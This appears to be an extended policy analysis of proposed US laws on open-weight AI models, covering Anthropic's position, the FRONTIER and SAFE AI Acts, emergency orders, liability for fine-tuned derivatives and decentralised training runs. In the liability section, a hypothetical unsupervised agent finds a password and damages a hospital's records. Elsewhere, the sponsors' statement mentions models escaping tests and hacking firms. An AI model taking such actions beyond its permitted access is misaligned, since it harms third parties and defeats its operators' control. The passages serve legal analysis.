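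Anthropic did not sign. On July 27 Amodei responded that the company had "never advocated" a ban on open weights, as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). In his full statement, published by Anthropic, he calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He rejects a ban on American businesses using Chinese models because legitimate American businesses are not the likely misusers. He adds that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition, which he says has never been his aim.

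He also wants the United States to stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, crack down on smuggling, and act against "industrial-scale" distillation. He wants every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to undergo mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release.

Amodei disagrees with the letter about who gains from open access. He thinks attackers are at least as likely as defenders to benefit more, particularly in biology, where a capable model might quickly help someone weaponise a virus while a defence would take years to deploy. He would settle the question by testing each model. He doesn't assume that open models will fail, and he mentions research on training methods that could make them safer.

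The technology writer Masnick (2026) argues in the Techdirt article *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that Anthropic wants to ban whatever makes open models good. He asks why distillation should also be restricted if tests catch dangerous abilities however a model got them, and he thinks the restriction would only weaken cheaper competitors. He adds that mandatory testing has legitimate purposes but can turn into box-checking that only the largest companies can afford.

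The argument about distillation overlooks one of Amodei's reasons. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger models than the United States and use them for war and repression. Testing before public release does nothing about a model that a government keeps for itself, but making American models harder to copy might. That measure therefore has a purpose besides safety testing, though one can doubt that it would work or suspect the motive of a company that loses sales to competing models.

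Masnick makes a stronger case about what a crackdown on distillation would do to open models. Many of the strongest ones are Chinese, and if distillation helped make them good, stopping it would leave volunteers with weaker models to build on. Small developers also distil when they fine-tune on a larger model's answers. A law limited to "industrial-scale" distillation, to use Amodei's term, would spare them only if it defined the scale. A rule against training on another company's outputs, with no minimum size, would make many hobby projects unlawful.

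The statement does not specify the threshold, who would do the testing, who would pay for it or what would happen to a model that failed, so it is unclear whether mandatory testing would amount to a ban. Amodei speaks favourably of proposals that exempt less capable models "such as those from startups and academia". Under such an exemption, the volunteer group would have nothing to do. The nonprofit laboratory would need tests for all three kinds of risk. It could publish its model if the model passed, but the measure would in effect ban publication if it failed, as SB 1047 could have.

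Anthropic had complained about a government restriction a month earlier. The Next Web compares that June statement with the letter and finds the same argument in both, that restricting one capable model takes it away from law-abiding users without removing the capability from the world. The comparison is fair but incomplete. Both arguments rest on marginal risk, but the government could reverse its decision on Fable after 18 days, whether that decision was to restrict the model or allow it. It could not reverse a decision to allow a model's release once the weights were published.

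The law firm Mishcon de Reya (2026) takes a middle position. It finds Anthropic's cybersecurity concerns credible, but expects that restricting access could favour large AI companies without stopping sophisticated attackers. It would base regulation on capability and enforceable controls, and treat openness as only one consideration.

### Limits on Chinese models and the people who fine-tune them

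The dispute over open weights continued in December, when the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to these models. It argued that businesses in every sector benefit from them, partly through lower costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

The ban that officials considered in July would have applied to American businesses, and Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese developers. Lawmakers could also choose a narrower restriction, such as barring Chinese models from federal contracts and sensitive infrastructure.

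None of these limits targets hobbyists. But Qwen is the most popular base for derivative models, so a rule about Chinese models has to specify whether it also covers their derivatives. The effect on someone who has fine-tuned Qwen would depend on the kind of limit.

| Possible limit | Whom it would bind | Likely effect on a fine-tuned Qwen model |
|---|---|---|
| No use in federal contracts or sensitive infrastructure | Contractors and operators | Still legal to publish; these users would have to avoid it |
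| No use by American businesses | All companies | Still legal to publish; its American users would be individuals and perhaps nonprofits |
| Sanctions on the Chinese developer | Americans who deal with that developer | Unclear, because a free download may or may not count as dealing |
| Action against distillation | Whoever copied the American model | Existing copies survive; later versions of the base may be worse or stop |

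The narrowest of these, a limit on federal contracts and sensitive infrastructure, would mostly create paperwork. Contractors, and cautious companies hoping to become contractors, would want to know where a model came from. Someone who fine-tuned Qwen directly could answer easily, but it would be much harder for someone who merged four models from Hugging Face, one of which descends from Qwen through several other people's versions. The rule could be strict enough to treat the merged model as Chinese, or lax enough to let a supplier disguise a Chinese model with an afternoon of fine-tuning. Either way, buyers would be safest choosing a model from a large American company with a compliance department.

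An adapter trained for Qwen doesn't fit a model with a different structure, so a developer who switched to one would have to repeat the training and check the results again. For a $1,000 project, that would cost roughly another $1,000, if a suitable alternative exists. There may be no alternative for a language that Qwen handles well and American models handle badly.

The security case is stronger for some uses than for others. A model that runs on a company's own machines doesn't have to send any data to China, and users can retrain it to remove political bias that they know about. They can't deliberately remove a hidden flaw that nobody has found, which is a reasonable worry for a power station but a poor reason to stop a volunteer from publishing a model fine-tuned to translate recipes.

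None of this would affect the hypothetical fine-tuner, who started from the nonprofit laboratory's model. The volunteer group and the laboratory trained their own models, so they would be affected only if a rule also covered models trained on text written by a Chinese model. The laboratory might even gain, because people who had to give up Qwen would be looking for another base model. If the government restricted Chinese models before paying for good American open ones, small developers would depend on whatever a few American companies chose to publish. Paying for the American models first would let those developers switch at modest cost.

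## The congressional bills of 2026: the FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act

Neither the FRONTIER Act nor the SAFE AI Act is law. Six members of the House of Representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. Unlike the White House's voluntary testing programme, it covers open-weight models. It would make every developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations publish a report, require audits of companies that spend billions on AI, and let the Commerce Secretary halt a model in an emergency. The SAFE AI Act is stricter. Its sponsors published an outline on November 19 and a discussion draft in early December.

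### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, spent months looking for a Democrat to support a federal AI law that would override state ones. The Institute for Law & AI reports that he won over Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her to back the bill. In June 2026 they released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft, which sponsors circulate for comment before introducing a bill.

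The draft's duties for frontier developers largely matched those in recent state laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The draft would also have written the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, into law. A summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists model tampering among the subjects CAISI's voluntary guidelines would cover. For open-source models, the draft proposed some cybersecurity studies and reports, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

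The FRONTIER Act grew out of that draft (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Capitol Releases carries a statement from Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing. Purser had doubts about the June draft but praised the new bill for overriding less state law and for its strong auditing rules.

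### Three tiers of developer

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) classifies developers by how much computing they use and how much money they earn and spend. The compute threshold appears in the bill as "10✖26", but the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* makes clear that this means 10^26.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with over 10^26 operations | Publish a transparency report at or before release; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
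| Large frontier developer | Also had over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | The same, plus a published safety framework, a yearly outside audit, and yearly registration with a fee |
| Very large frontier developer | Also had over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | All of these, plus continuing assessment by a licensed independent verification organisation |

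The bill measures revenue and spending over the previous 36 months, and a developer must pass both tests to move up a tier. The nonprofit laboratory's $120 million is 12% of the spending needed for the second tier, so the laboratory stays in the first. The bill counts only amounts "paid or incurred", which seems to leave out donated machine time. The volunteer group falls outside the bill because it is at 2.3% of the compute threshold. A new under secretary of commerce would run the programme. The under secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so only another law could bring the group in.

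In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, says the bill focuses "only on the handful of companies" at the front of the field. The audits do apply only to those companies, but the transparency report, incident rules, emergency orders and fines apply to every frontier developer. The fines run up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting separately, whereas SB 53 fines only large developers. The July text would also override state rules on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. The laboratory would then write one federal report instead of one for each state, but it could be fined for the first time for failing to publish it.

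A small developer's report is short and covers much the same basic facts that SB 53 requires. It must also describe risk assessments carried out under the developer's safety framework, but only large developers need a framework. The laboratory could therefore publish a dangerous model without testing it and still comply. The sponsors' summary suggests otherwise, describing a report on capabilities and risk assessments from all frontier developers. A nonprofit that read only the summary might pay for tests that the bill doesn't require.

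The incident rules fit open weights less well. The bill counts "loss of control" of a model as a critical safety incident but does not define the term, and anyone who publishes weights gives up control on purpose. An official would be unlikely to treat a planned release as an incident, but a definition could remove the doubt. Unauthorised modification of the weights also counts as an incident. A laboratory whose copyright licence allows every kind of modification would have no modifications to report, but one whose licence forbids removing the safeguards might have to report any removal it learned about, and do so within 72 hours. A licence with no safety terms would therefore be the safest for the developer, as it is under the EU's guidelines.

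### Publishing weights as a substantial modification

A frontier developer needs a new transparency report whenever it deploys a model with a "substantial modification". The bill defines this as a significant change in how a model is deployed that requires an assessment of catastrophic risk, and gives "releasing a model weight" as one example.

The nonprofit laboratory would write one report if it published its weights on the first day. If it followed the common advice to release in stages, it would write one when it opened the model to users on a server and probably another when it published the weights. For a laboratory with no safety framework, the second report would mostly repeat the first with a new date, so the extra report should not discourage anyone from releasing in stages.

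The rule has more effect on a large developer. A company that had tested a model behind its own filters could not rely on the old report when it published the weights, because the filters would no longer protect anyone. It would have to disclose what it had assessed for the new kind of release. This is sensible, since publishing the weights can greatly change a model's risks even though the model itself stays the same.

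The definition is harder to apply to a harmless model. Publishing weights might always require an assessment, or only when the model has an ability that its hosting had restricted. The under secretary would have 180 days after the bill became law to write criteria. If the criteria treated every release of weights as substantial, officials could come to expect assessments from small developers too, although the bill never directly requires those developers to make them.

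The bill allows one delay that could help with staged releases. A developer that first gives a model to partners under confidentiality terms for security reasons may hold back the public report if it sends the report to the under secretary. The government would then learn about an open model before its weights were released. Otherwise, a developer can publish the report and the weights together.

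### Whether the fine-tuner is a frontier developer

The fine-tuner's model is a frontier model because the bill counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning. It is less clear whether the fine-tuner is a frontier developer, which the bill defines as an entity that has trained, or started training, a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power" that meets the threshold.

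"Using" could refer to the developer's own computing, in which case the fine-tuner would have no obligations, as under SB 53. This reading gives the phrase a purpose, because every frontier model by definition took more than 10^26 operations, and the phrase would add nothing if it meant only that. But the bill counts the original training run toward the total, so an official could argue that the fine-tuner's model meets the threshold because of the laboratory's computing.

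The first reading is better, though it has weaker support here than under SB 53, where the test is what "the person has used". A mistake would also cost more, because this bill's fines apply to small developers too.

The word "entity" may also protect the fine-tuner. The bill does not define it, but elsewhere refers to "each person or entity" that wants to become an auditor, which suggests that a person is not an entity. If so, an individual might never count as a frontier developer. A court might reject this argument because it would also exempt a very rich person who trained a dangerous model from scratch, which the sponsors almost certainly did not intend.

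A clause that counted only the computing a developer had used itself would make clear that hobbyists are exempt, and a rule like the EU's one-third test could cover much larger modifications. The bill requires the under secretary to set thresholds that exclude developers whose activities present no catastrophic risk, but it does not clearly allow the under secretary to change who counts as a developer.

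### Emergency orders before publication

The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict any frontier developer's work on a model, or its release, if the model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines catastrophic risk much as SB 53 does.

The bill defines "imminent" more broadly than the word suggests. An imminent catastrophic risk is a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. A model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon might meet this test as soon as it existed, even if nobody had planned an attack.

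The Secretary could begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgement. Before issuing it, the Secretary would normally warn the developer and allow a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger left no time. The order would last at most 45 days. The developer could ask for a hearing inside the department within 10 days of receiving the order. The Secretary would have to show adequate evidence at the hearing, and a decision would be due within 30 days. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it any number of times by making new findings.

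These rules include some of the safeguards that the encryption cases suggest, such as defined grounds, deadlines and a burden of proof on the government, but not prompt access to a judge. No court could review the merits of a provisional order until a final order replaced it, although a developer could still argue that the law itself was unconstitutional. To challenge the final order, the developer would have to sue in Washington, and the court could overturn the order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

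For the nonprofit laboratory, 45 days is a long time, since attention to a new open model lasts about six weeks on average. A violation could cost up to $10 million a day, so twelve days could cost as much as the whole training budget. Wilful violations could bring up to 10 years in prison.

The bill also lets the Secretary restrict particular "means or channels of access", so an order could allow the laboratory to run its model on a server but forbid it to publish the weights. If the laboratory could not retrain the model to make the dangerous ability hard to restore, an order renewed every 90 days would in effect ban open release of that model.

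The bill is also ambiguous about marginal risk. It covers help with weapons only if the help "is not publicly available", which suggests that the laboratory could point to a rival model that anyone can already download. But a later passage excludes only information that people can find in a similar form outside foundation models. The laboratory could cite a textbook under either passage, but it could not cite the rival model, even a small one, if officials relied on the later passage.

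The main practical difficulty is that the Secretary may not know about an open model in time. The bill does not require notice or a waiting period before release. Independent verification organisations could see what very large developers were doing and would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary about an imminent catastrophic risk, but nobody would have that access to the nonprofit laboratory. The Secretary might learn of the danger from a whistleblower or from tests of a similar closed model. Otherwise, the government could first learn of a dangerous open model from the report published with its weights.

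### Emergency orders after publication

Once the weights are public, an order could make the laboratory delete its upload, shut down any server it ran and stop working on the model, but could not remove the copies on other people's machines.

The bill is meant to extend each order to modified versions of the model, including fine-tuned, quantised or merged ones, unless the order specifies otherwise. An order also covers new models that developers train after it arrives, if they train them largely on the original's outputs or weights. On its own, this passage would seem to require thousands of hobbyists to stop sharing their work.

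Under another passage, an order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows about the order and "acts in concert or participation" with them. Someone who downloaded the laboratory's model last month and fine-tuned it alone is not acting in concert with the laboratory. On this reading, the fine-tuner could keep the adapted model online, and the rule on modified versions mainly stops the laboratory from avoiding an order by publishing a slightly altered model or asking someone else to do so. But the penalty is $10 million a day, so few people with $1,000 projects would want to test that reading.

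Hugging Face would be in a harder position. It would know about the order and would host the laboratory's files at the laboratory's request, so a court might find that it was participating. It has no such relationship with the laboratory when it hosts other people's derivatives. A cautious platform might still remove them all, including merges in which the banned model was one of several ancestors. Volunteers whose models were removed would probably have no right to the hearing, because the bill gives that right to the developer named in the order.

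Under an order, the rule on modified models would by default forbid the laboratory from publishing a safer version. This could do harm, because many ordinary users would switch to a corrected model if the laboratory offered one. The Secretary would therefore need to exempt repairs in the text of the order.

The emergency section would also be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to limit a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to stop limits imposed on that ground by other means. That would discourage a repeat of the June 2026 export letter to Anthropic, but might not prevent one, because the department could argue that access by foreign military intelligence is a different ground.

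### The SAFE AI Act

Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy sponsor the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the sponsors' December draft with two others and calls it the strongest. The bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's models gained abilities and require a set level of human oversight.

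Critics say that the draft would require federal permission to publish a model. Formally, a power to block a release is weaker than a release licence, because a developer that hears nothing may publish instead of having to wait for approval. Compulsory tests before release reduce that difference, because the developer must still wait for the evaluators. A fixed deadline, after which the developer could publish, would restore much of the difference.

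The criticism better fits Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which came out the same week and would require approval before anyone released an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues call it a full licensing regime. Under that bill, the nonprofit laboratory could not legally upload its model's weights until officials agreed, even if the model had passed every test the laboratory knew of.

The MONITOR and FRONTIER bills rely on independent verification organisations, while the SAFE AI Act would use government staff. If the government also paid for the tests, a nonprofit laboratory would not have to find and hire an auditor. But testing before internal use could slow a laboratory whose outside collaborators try unfinished versions every week.

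The safety standards would amount to a ban on open release if they required monitoring or withdrawal, because no open model could meet that requirement. If they instead required a test of dangerous abilities, a harmless open model could pass.

Most of the draft would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues call its biggest problem. Emergency halting orders would be available almost immediately. During those 18 months, the government could halt a hosted model already in use, but it would have to stop an open model before publication, without the tests meant to identify dangers.

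The sponsors have not directly answered the objections about open weights. They argue more generally, in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), that no industry should police itself, and that AI companies are writing their own rules while their models escape from tests and hack other firms. Maloy adds that developers of the most powerful systems should show they have "done their homework" before those systems are widely used. Jacobs describes the emergency power as a targeted one for serious and immediate danger.

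That is a good argument for testing the laboratory's model once before publication, while the laboratory can still change its mind, but it doesn't cover what the laboratory should do about the model afterwards. The announcement refers to frontier models throughout, so the law would most likely not cover the volunteer group. Whether it would cover the fine-tuner again depends on whether the final text counts computing inherited from the base model.

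### Liability for derivative models

The critics also claim that the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for versions that other people fine-tune. According to Hashim and colleagues, the draft holds developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That fits an AI agent that breaks into a stranger's computer while doing an ordinary task. It fits less well when a criminal tells a model to attack somebody, because the model then does what its user intended. The claim about fine-tuned versions is right only if a fine-tuned copy still counts as the original developer's model, a question that matters a great deal for open weights.

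Suppose someone downloads the nonprofit laboratory's model, spends $1,000 fine-tuning it to manage office accounts, and lets it run unsupervised. The model gets stuck, finds a password and damages a hospital's records. The hospital never agreed to the laboratory's copyright licence, so the licence's liability disclaimer would not defeat the hospital's claim against the laboratory.

A law could make a laboratory pay for harm from anything built from its weights. The laboratory could not limit that risk by being careful, since it doesn't choose who fine-tunes the model or what they connect it to. It could not estimate the risk either, because a popular base model gains about 200 derivatives a day. Insurers would probably refuse to cover it. A large company might accept the risk for a few important releases, but a nonprofit board could not. Members of a volunteer group could lose their savings,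 since no legal entity would shield them from a claim. Unlimited liability would therefore do more than most of the paperwork in these bills to restrict open release to a few large companies.

Holding the original developer responsible only for the exact file it published would be too lenient. Removing a model's refusals is cheap and common, so a laboratory that relied on them alone to keep a model from helping with weapons should have expected somebody to remove them.

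A middle rule would hold the laboratory responsible for changes it should have foreseen at release, and the person who modified the model for new dangers they introduced. If the hospital's lawyers showed that the original model often stole passwords when it got stuck, the laboratory might pay. If the model started doing so only after the fine-tuning, or because its user had given it far more access than the model card advised, the laboratory would not pay. If the laboratory had tested its model with the refusals removed, it could use the results to show that it had taken care.

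This rule would be harder to apply to merged models. A merge of four models might behave badly even if none of the four did so alone, and nobody could say which one was at fault. Whoever merged and published them could at least have tested the result, but is also the least likely to have the money to pay for the damage.

The FRONTIER Act creates no new right for injured people to sue developers, but it leaves generally applicable state laws in place, so a hospital could still bring an ordinary negligence claim. People could sue licensed auditors only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. If an auditor wrongly approved a model, the developer alone would face the claims for damage.

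### The other proposals and the next Congress

Senators have been negotiating a separate bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Like SB 1047, a duty of care would raise the question of how much a laboratory must do about misuse that it can foresee but cannot prevent once a model is published.

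Anthropic has also circulated a draft bill among lawmakers, and Politico published it in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that it is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is today. After AI safety advocates protested, the company said it would revise the draft, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Limits on the government's power to intervene would matter most for open weights, because nobody can recall them after a wrong decision.

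The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would go further than the other bills. Reason magazine reported in November that it would outlaw superintelligent systems and those with certain precursor traits. A developer could not make a model with one of those traits lawful by filing reports or passing tests.

| Text | Stage in early December 2026 | Main control over release |
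|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft from June | Reports and safety frameworks like those in state laws |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Introduced as H.R. 9925 | Report at release; emergency orders |
| FRONTIER Act, revised text | Trahan's new version, without Obernolte | Outside evaluation; power to block dangerous models |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government tests and standards; power to block |
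| MONITOR Act | Introduced by Schiff | Approval before release |
| Senate negotiators' text | Draft reported in September | Duty of care; power to block |
| Anthropic's bill | Leaked draft, under revision | Weaker than the FRONTIER Act, in Hashim's view |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced in September | Prohibition |

The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses, and its sponsors must introduce it again. Democrats take control in January, which gives Trahan, Schiff, Jacobs and Beyer a better chance of a hearing. Trahan is still talking to Obernolte about the revised FRONTIER Act. The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three December proposals with a Republican sponsor, Maloy.

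None of those three would override stronger state laws, according to Hashim and colleagues. The nonprofit laboratory would therefore lose the main convenience of the July bill. It could have to satisfy federal testers and file reports in California and New York, and each new state law could define a modified model differently. Large companies can pay lawyers to keep track of these rules. A nonprofit would be better off if Congress let one report satisfy every state that requires the same facts, which would not have to weaken any state's safety rules.

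The White House's AI task force, the SI Force, has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, a deadline that may come before Congress acts. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act are still asking experts and safety leaders for comments on their text. Before the bill is introduced, open-weight developers can therefore ask for a clear definition of who counts as a developer, a deadline for tests and a limit on liability for changes made by other people.

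## Models trained by many people over the internet: who would have to file?

The bills before Congress leave it unclear whether someone who fine-tunes a model counts as its developer. The question is harder when dozens or hundreds of people train a model from scratch, each on their own computer. Several groups have done this since 2024 over ordinary internet connections. The largest run used about 5 × 10^23 operations, which exceeds the EU's threshold for a general-purpose model but is only 0.5% of the threshold in the American laws. Nobody in the United States has to file for such a model yet, but the runs are growing fast.

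### How strangers train one model together

Chips in a data centre update each other several times a second during training, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Home connections are far too slow for that. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that training a 671-billion-parameter model this way would take about 5,000 years at typical upload speeds.

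The usual solution is to exchange results less often. Every participant starts with the same copy of the weights and trains it alone on a different share of the text. After a fixed number of steps, each participant calculates how much its weights have changed, then compresses and shares the difference. Everyone averages the differences and applies the result, so they all start the next round with the same improved copy. Researchers have run up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality.

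*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which computers trained for 20 minutes and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates. Each participant sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes, rounded to two bits each, which made each update more than 146 times smaller. The participant stored what it had left out and added it to the next round.

Each participant in that run had to hold the whole model, which took at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, puts the rent for such a machine at about $50 an hour and argues that almost nobody can join as a result. Cruz's company builds a rival system, but the price alone rules out most hobbyists.

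The alternative approach splits the model so that each computer holds only a few layers. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) used it to train Pluralis-8B in 40 days on 330 contributors' computers, most of which had consumer graphics cards. Computers joined the run 669 times and left it 607 times.

Spreading training across many participants makes it less efficient. Epoch AI reports that going from one participant to eight can hurt a model as much as cutting its training compute by a third. A model trained over the internet may therefore cross a legal compute threshold while being weaker than a data-centre model trained with the same compute.

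### The runs so far

The table compares five training runs over the internet with Marin 535B, a community project that trains in a data centre. The compute figures for Consilience, Covenant-72B, Orion-100B and Pluralis-8B are calculated with the usual formula of six operations per parameter per token.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Whose computers | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
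| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 14 approved participants at a time | 6 × 10^22 |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Approved participants | 2.9 × 10^23 |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | At least 70 participants, open entry | 4.8 × 10^23 |
| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 48 rented chips, no outsiders | 6.6 × 10^20 |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 330 computers, open entry | 2.6 × 10^22 |
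| Marin 535B (2026) | 535 billion, 23 billion active | 18 trillion | Donated data-centre machines | 2.7 × 10^24 (planned) |

Of the five internet runs, only Consilience and Covenant-72B passed the EU's training compute threshold of 10^23 operations. Orion-100B has more parameters than Covenant-72B but used about 1/700 of the compute, because its developers stopped training after two days to save money. If Covenant AI, the company behind Covenant-72B, supplies the model in the EU, it will probably have to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The model's Apache licence should exempt it from the other requirements.

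No model trained over the internet so far gives much reason to delay its release. *ImportAI 449* (2026) describes Covenant-72B as something that would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but is "a bit old fashioned in 2026". Releasing it probably adds almost no risk when people can download Kimi K3.

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest data-centre runs. The compute used in internet runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Recent growth looks slower. Covenant-72B came out 15 months after INTELLECT-1 and used eight times as much compute, a rate of about fivefold a year.

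If training compute again grew 20-fold a year, starting from Covenant-72B, the largest run would pass 10^25 operations in spring 2027 and 10^26 around the end of that year. At fivefold a year, it would reach those levels in early 2028 and mid-2029. Two runs are weak evidence for a trend, so either set of dates could be far off.

Epoch AI expects a shortage of computers to be a bigger obstacle to training over the internet than slow connections. At its peak, the largest volunteer computing project ever, the protein simulator folding@home, had enough computing power for a training run of about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days. An AI project that size would face the EU's full systemic-risk duties but reach only a fifth of the American threshold of 10^26. Epoch AI doubts that internet runs will match frontier models this decade. But the legal thresholds stay fixed as frontier models advance,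 so an internet run could cross the American threshold and still be far behind the best models.

### Community projects with an institution behind them

Community projects can train models on machines their contributors don't own. BigScience, a workshop of about a thousand researchers coordinated by Hugging Face, used a French public supercomputer to train BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model from 2022. The volunteers who started EleutherAI in 2020 relied on donated data-centre time, and they set up a nonprofit in 2023.

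Marin is the largest current example. Its developers publish their code, data choices and training results on GitHub while the run is still going. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) reports that a gift from the Jen-Hsun and Lori Huang Foundation provided the computing and that the main phase of training was due to end on December 1. Marin has grown from one full-time employee to ten since it joined Open Athena in 2025, according to Hall's *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (2026).

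Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) puts Marin's planned compute at about 2.7 × 10^24 operations, slightly more than the invented volunteer group used. The group's run is therefore realistic, but it used nearly five times as much compute as Covenant-72B. For now, a group that wants to train at that scale will probably need a donor with a data centre. Most donors will want a contract, and if the group is unincorporated, a regulator can easily find whoever signs it.

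### Who trained the model

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to a person who has "trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations. Suppose a future training run passes that level on computers lent by 1,000 people.

The person or company that started the run best fits the wording. A company that rents Amazon's servers clearly uses them, even though it doesn't own them. On this reading, whoever directed the 1,000 borrowed computers used all of their output. If the law counted only each owner's share, about 10^23 operations on average, the model would have no frontier developer.

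In practice, a company has usually started the run, as Prime Intellect did for INTELLECT-1 and Pluralis Research did for Pluralis-8B. Such companies also keep some control after opening a run to strangers. Covenant AI's system scores the updates that participants send and selects which ones to use. Pluralis has an "Authorizer" that admits computers and assigns them to parts of the model. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) reserve "decentralised" for training with no central coordinator, and found that no system had fully achieved it.

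It can still be hard for a regulator to tell who is in charge when insiders themselves disagree. Covenant-72B ran on Bittensor, a blockchain network that rewards contributors with a tradable token. In April 2026 Covenant AI left the network and alleged that Bittensor's co-founder, Jacob Steeves, still had authority over it, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre': Covenant AI exits Bittensor, TAO drops 15%* (2026). The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) reports that Steeves rejected the company's claim that he had suspended the network's payments and said he could not do so.

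People who lent computers did some of the training, so the word "trained" could cover them too. But they did not choose the data or decide on release, and treating each of them as a developer could produce 1,000 reports on one model. Many would also be hard to find. The *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (2024) thanks Hugging Face and several other companies, along with contributors known only by names such as "washout_segment_0b".

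Some contributors do not update the model's weights. More than 800 computers took part in Prime Intellect's next project, *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which improved an existing 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. Most of the computing was used to generate trial answers for the model to learn from. A law would have to specify whether that work counts as training, as the EU's guidelines partly do for synthetic training data.

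Buying a network's token on an exchange is not training a model, but someone who used tokens to vote for a particular training run comes closer to initiating it, especially if the vote released the money for the run.

Under California's wording, a person who only uploads the finished file does not have to file a report, because uploading is not training. In the EU, the duties usually fall on the coordinator.

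The uploader still matters, because every active participant in a run like Covenant-72B holds a full copy of the weights and could publish it before whoever started the run has written a report. Under SB 53's exception for development, the person or group that started the run probably would not owe a report when participants first receive the weights. If anyone with suitable hardware can join, a safety review has to happen before the model becomes dangerous, which may be well before training ends.

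Splitting the model among participants avoids this problem but could make the model harder to shut down. No participant in Pluralis-8B held all the weights, although Pluralis itself ran the services that saved the model's progress. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) proposes a design that would prevent anyone from ever assembling a model's full weights. People could use such a model only through the network, so it would not be open-weight and there would be no file to upload. If the network had no operator, officials would have nobody to order to shut it down.

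### A model with 203 successive winners

Teutonic-I came out of a 70-day competition on Bittensor in the summer of 2026. Competitors took the current best version, trained it further with any data and method they liked, and entered the result. An entry became the new champion if it was measurably better at predicting text. According to dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, the model's page on Hugging Face, the competition held 2,163 contests and produced 203 champions, of which the 191st was the best.

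The competitor who made that version trained only the last small improvement, and there may be no single competitor who meets the EU's one-third test for modified models. The organisers set the rules and ran the contests, so they arguably initiated the training, but they did not choose what anyone trained on. The model page does not give the total compute, and it is unclear whether the total should include the 1,960 losing entries. The page also omits the names and licences of the datasets, so a summary of the training data for EU regulators would be very hard to write now.

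The model averages 62% on 11 benchmarks, compared with 58% for Covenant-72B, which has about eight times as many parameters. Later competitions could plausibly produce a model that matters for safety. The organisers, who already required every entry to use the same model structure, could fix most of the record-keeping by also requiring each entry to list its data and compute.

### What members could owe

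When a group has no legal entity, its members' liability for what the group does varies by country. In the United States, people who run a business together for profit can become partners without signing anything, and each partner can be liable for all of the partnership's debts. Members of a nonprofit association are generally liable only for what they did or approved themselves.

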